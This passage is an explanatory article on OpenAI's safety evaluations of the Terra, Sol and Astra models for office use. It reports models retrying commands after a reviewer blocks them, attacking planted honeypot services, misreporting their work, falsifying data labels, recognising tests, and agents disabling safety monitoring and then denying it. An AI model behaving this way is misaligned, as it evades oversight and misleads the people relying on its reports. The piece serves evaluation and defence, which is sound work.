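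The new Terra would be no better than the old one only if the old Terra had failed less than half as often as Sol on warnings and about a quarter as often on messages. That's possible, but the office results give no evidence of it. The old Terra and Sol had the same rate, 0.4%, for circumvented restrictions, the category closest to the warnings test.

OpenAI's claim about staying in scope is probably right. Wheatley's suggestion that Terra's added capability came with a slight loss of safety looks wrong if the comparison is with GPT-5.6 Terra. It does hold if the comparison is with Astra, which did better on both tests and costs ten times as much per token.

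GPT-5.6 Terra is a weak baseline, though. When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models, it reported that they were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Some of the progress since then may only have reversed that increase.

### Blocked commands and off-limits targets

In Codex's Auto-review feature, a second model checks certain commands before they run. If it judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything substantively similar. The addendum's test of this feature starts just after such a refusal. The agent may stop or find a safer alternative, but it fails if it retries much the same thing or tries to get around the review.

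Retries made up nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's 5% failure rate. Astra had none. OpenAI wrote both this test and the warnings test after finishing Astra's training, so it can't have trained Astra on them.

This test matters to anyone who lets Terra work unattended in Codex, because a reviewer can make mistakes. If it wrongly approves one dangerous command in 20, an agent that stops after a refusal has a 5% chance of getting such a command approved. That rises to about 40% if the agent rewords the command and tries ten times, assuming the reviewer's mistakes are independent.

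The honeypot test measures whether a model respects restrictions that nobody has spelled out. A honeypot is a tempting target that testers plant to see whether someone attacks it. OpenAI takes the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the exploit-development benchmark, where an agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI then puts a second flag in a nearby service that isn't part of the exercise. Attacking that service is easier than solving the assigned problem, but a well-behaved model should leave it alone however often it has failed at the problem.

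GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot 55.4% of the time at max effort. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time. OpenAI didn't train Astra on honeypots of this kind, although it penalizes cheating during training in general. OpenAI warns that results from two planted services in one type of exercise are weak evidence about other tasks.

This test bears on Terra's Critical cybersecurity rating, because a model that can attack well-protected systems must recognize which ones it may attack. In an office, the same weakness might lead an agent that can't reconcile two accounts to make the numbers match by changing last month's closed ledger, which any bookkeeper would know to leave alone without being told.

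### Does it admit what went wrong?

The two percentages are about crossing limits, so they are not evidence for or against OpenAI's claim that Terra discloses problems more reliably.

OpenAI tests honesty with users in two ways. In the first, the model does coding tasks that OpenAI picked because they tend to elicit misleading claims. It fails if its final message misrepresents the work, for example by falsely stating that it ran checks or that something is still running in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about four times as often as Astra at max effort.

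In the second test, the model gets a question that normally requires a search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't mention this. For example, if Terra couldn't look up a tax rate for a Portuguese invoice and entered the one it remembered, it would have to tell the clerk that the rate needed checking to pass, even if the rate was right. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra.

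OpenAI runs both tests without the standard instructions it adds in its own products to prevent this sort of deception. Developers who use the API also start without those instructions, so the test conditions may be fairly realistic for them.

The new Terra probably improved here too, because Astra improved so much and Terra guesses far less than its predecessor on factual questions. But a model can admit that it doesn't know a fact and still hide that it skipped a step. Progress on disclosure can also reverse. In November, Mowshowitz noted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

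A firm can easily check this itself by giving Terra 50 invoices, five of them impossible to enter, and counting how many of the five appear in the final report.

### Did Terra recognize the tests?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI looks for it in the model's written reasoning, which might include remarks that a company looks invented or speculation about what the grader wants. According to Wheatley, OpenAI's researchers found evidence of it in Terra.

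A model's awareness that it is being tested casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. The model may be behaving well only because of the test, but a broken rule is harder to dismiss if the model suspected that someone was watching.

Still, a model might also be careless because it thinks nothing in the test is real. Suppose Terra recognized the test in 20% of the runs behind the 30% figure. If it behaved perfectly in those runs, it broke restrictions in 37.5% of the others. If it broke restrictions in all of them, the rate in the others was 12.5%. That rate would fall to zero only if Terra had recognized the test in every run where it broke restrictions, which is 30% of the total. A perfect score is less reliable evidence, because it would show nothing about real work if the model had recognized the test in every run.

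Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at xhigh effort and 50.6% at max, OpenAI reports. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because awareness was so common and testing lasted only three days.

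OpenAI's best answer to this problem is to make its tests look more like real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write new endings. Another AI simulated the responses of their tools. OpenAI then counted actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking:

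| Result of the simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with minor flags | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning that showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra had 53% fewer serious flags across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out those in which either model's reasoning showed awareness. So the awareness that Astra wrote down doesn't explain its better behavior, though awareness it didn't write down still could. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

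Astra got minor flags, for things like overstating success, on about one task in seven.

At its "none" setting, Terra produces no written reasoning to check for signs of awareness. A firm using this setting will learn more from its own records, such as how often a clerk had to undo one of Terra's actions, than from any test of the model's internal reasoning.

### The UK AI Security Institute's simulations

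The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would stay inside a cybersecurity exercise or attack open-source software on the internet. It simulated hard exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system.

Astra exceeded its limits in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo's labelling test had a similar pattern, with no false labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm false labels would do.

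If Terra responds to clear rules in the same way, a firm can prevent many problems by writing the limits down. "Enter the invoices" leaves open whether Terra may create a supplier, merge two duplicates or email someone about a missing order number. A short list of what it must not do costs almost nothing when its tokens are cached. But the warnings test suggests Terra will sometimes work around even a clear barrier, so the firm should also remove any permissions the job doesn't need.

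The institute also found that Astra often asked the user for permission before it acted, but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies. A firm should therefore make sure that an out-of-office message can't count as approval. In a separate simulation of work at an AI company, the institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted.

Astra often considered that the exercise might not be real, and it sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The results would be much less worrying if it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, and the institute is running further experiments to find out whether it did. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they went beyond their limits, so a model's belief that its target is fake doesn't offer much protection.

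### What have Terra's relatives done outside tests?

In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal agents, running on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, had disabled safety monitoring during routine coding work and that one of them had then denied it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026). Neither agent ran on Terra, but Sol and Astra are the two models a customer would most naturally choose instead, so paying more doesn't remove this kind of risk. Astra's involvement is also a reason not to rely too heavily on its perfect score on the auto-review test.

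*GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over these same problems, although TechSpot describes it as a delay. In internal tests, the model had acted deceptively, done things without permission and reported its actions inaccurately. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that it fell short of the company's standard on scope, authorization and reporting.

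OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra four weeks later, so it presumably judged that Terra met that standard. This is modest evidence in Terra's favor. It suggests that OpenAI was checking for the right things and was willing to stop a launch, but it doesn't show how far Terra exceeded the standard.
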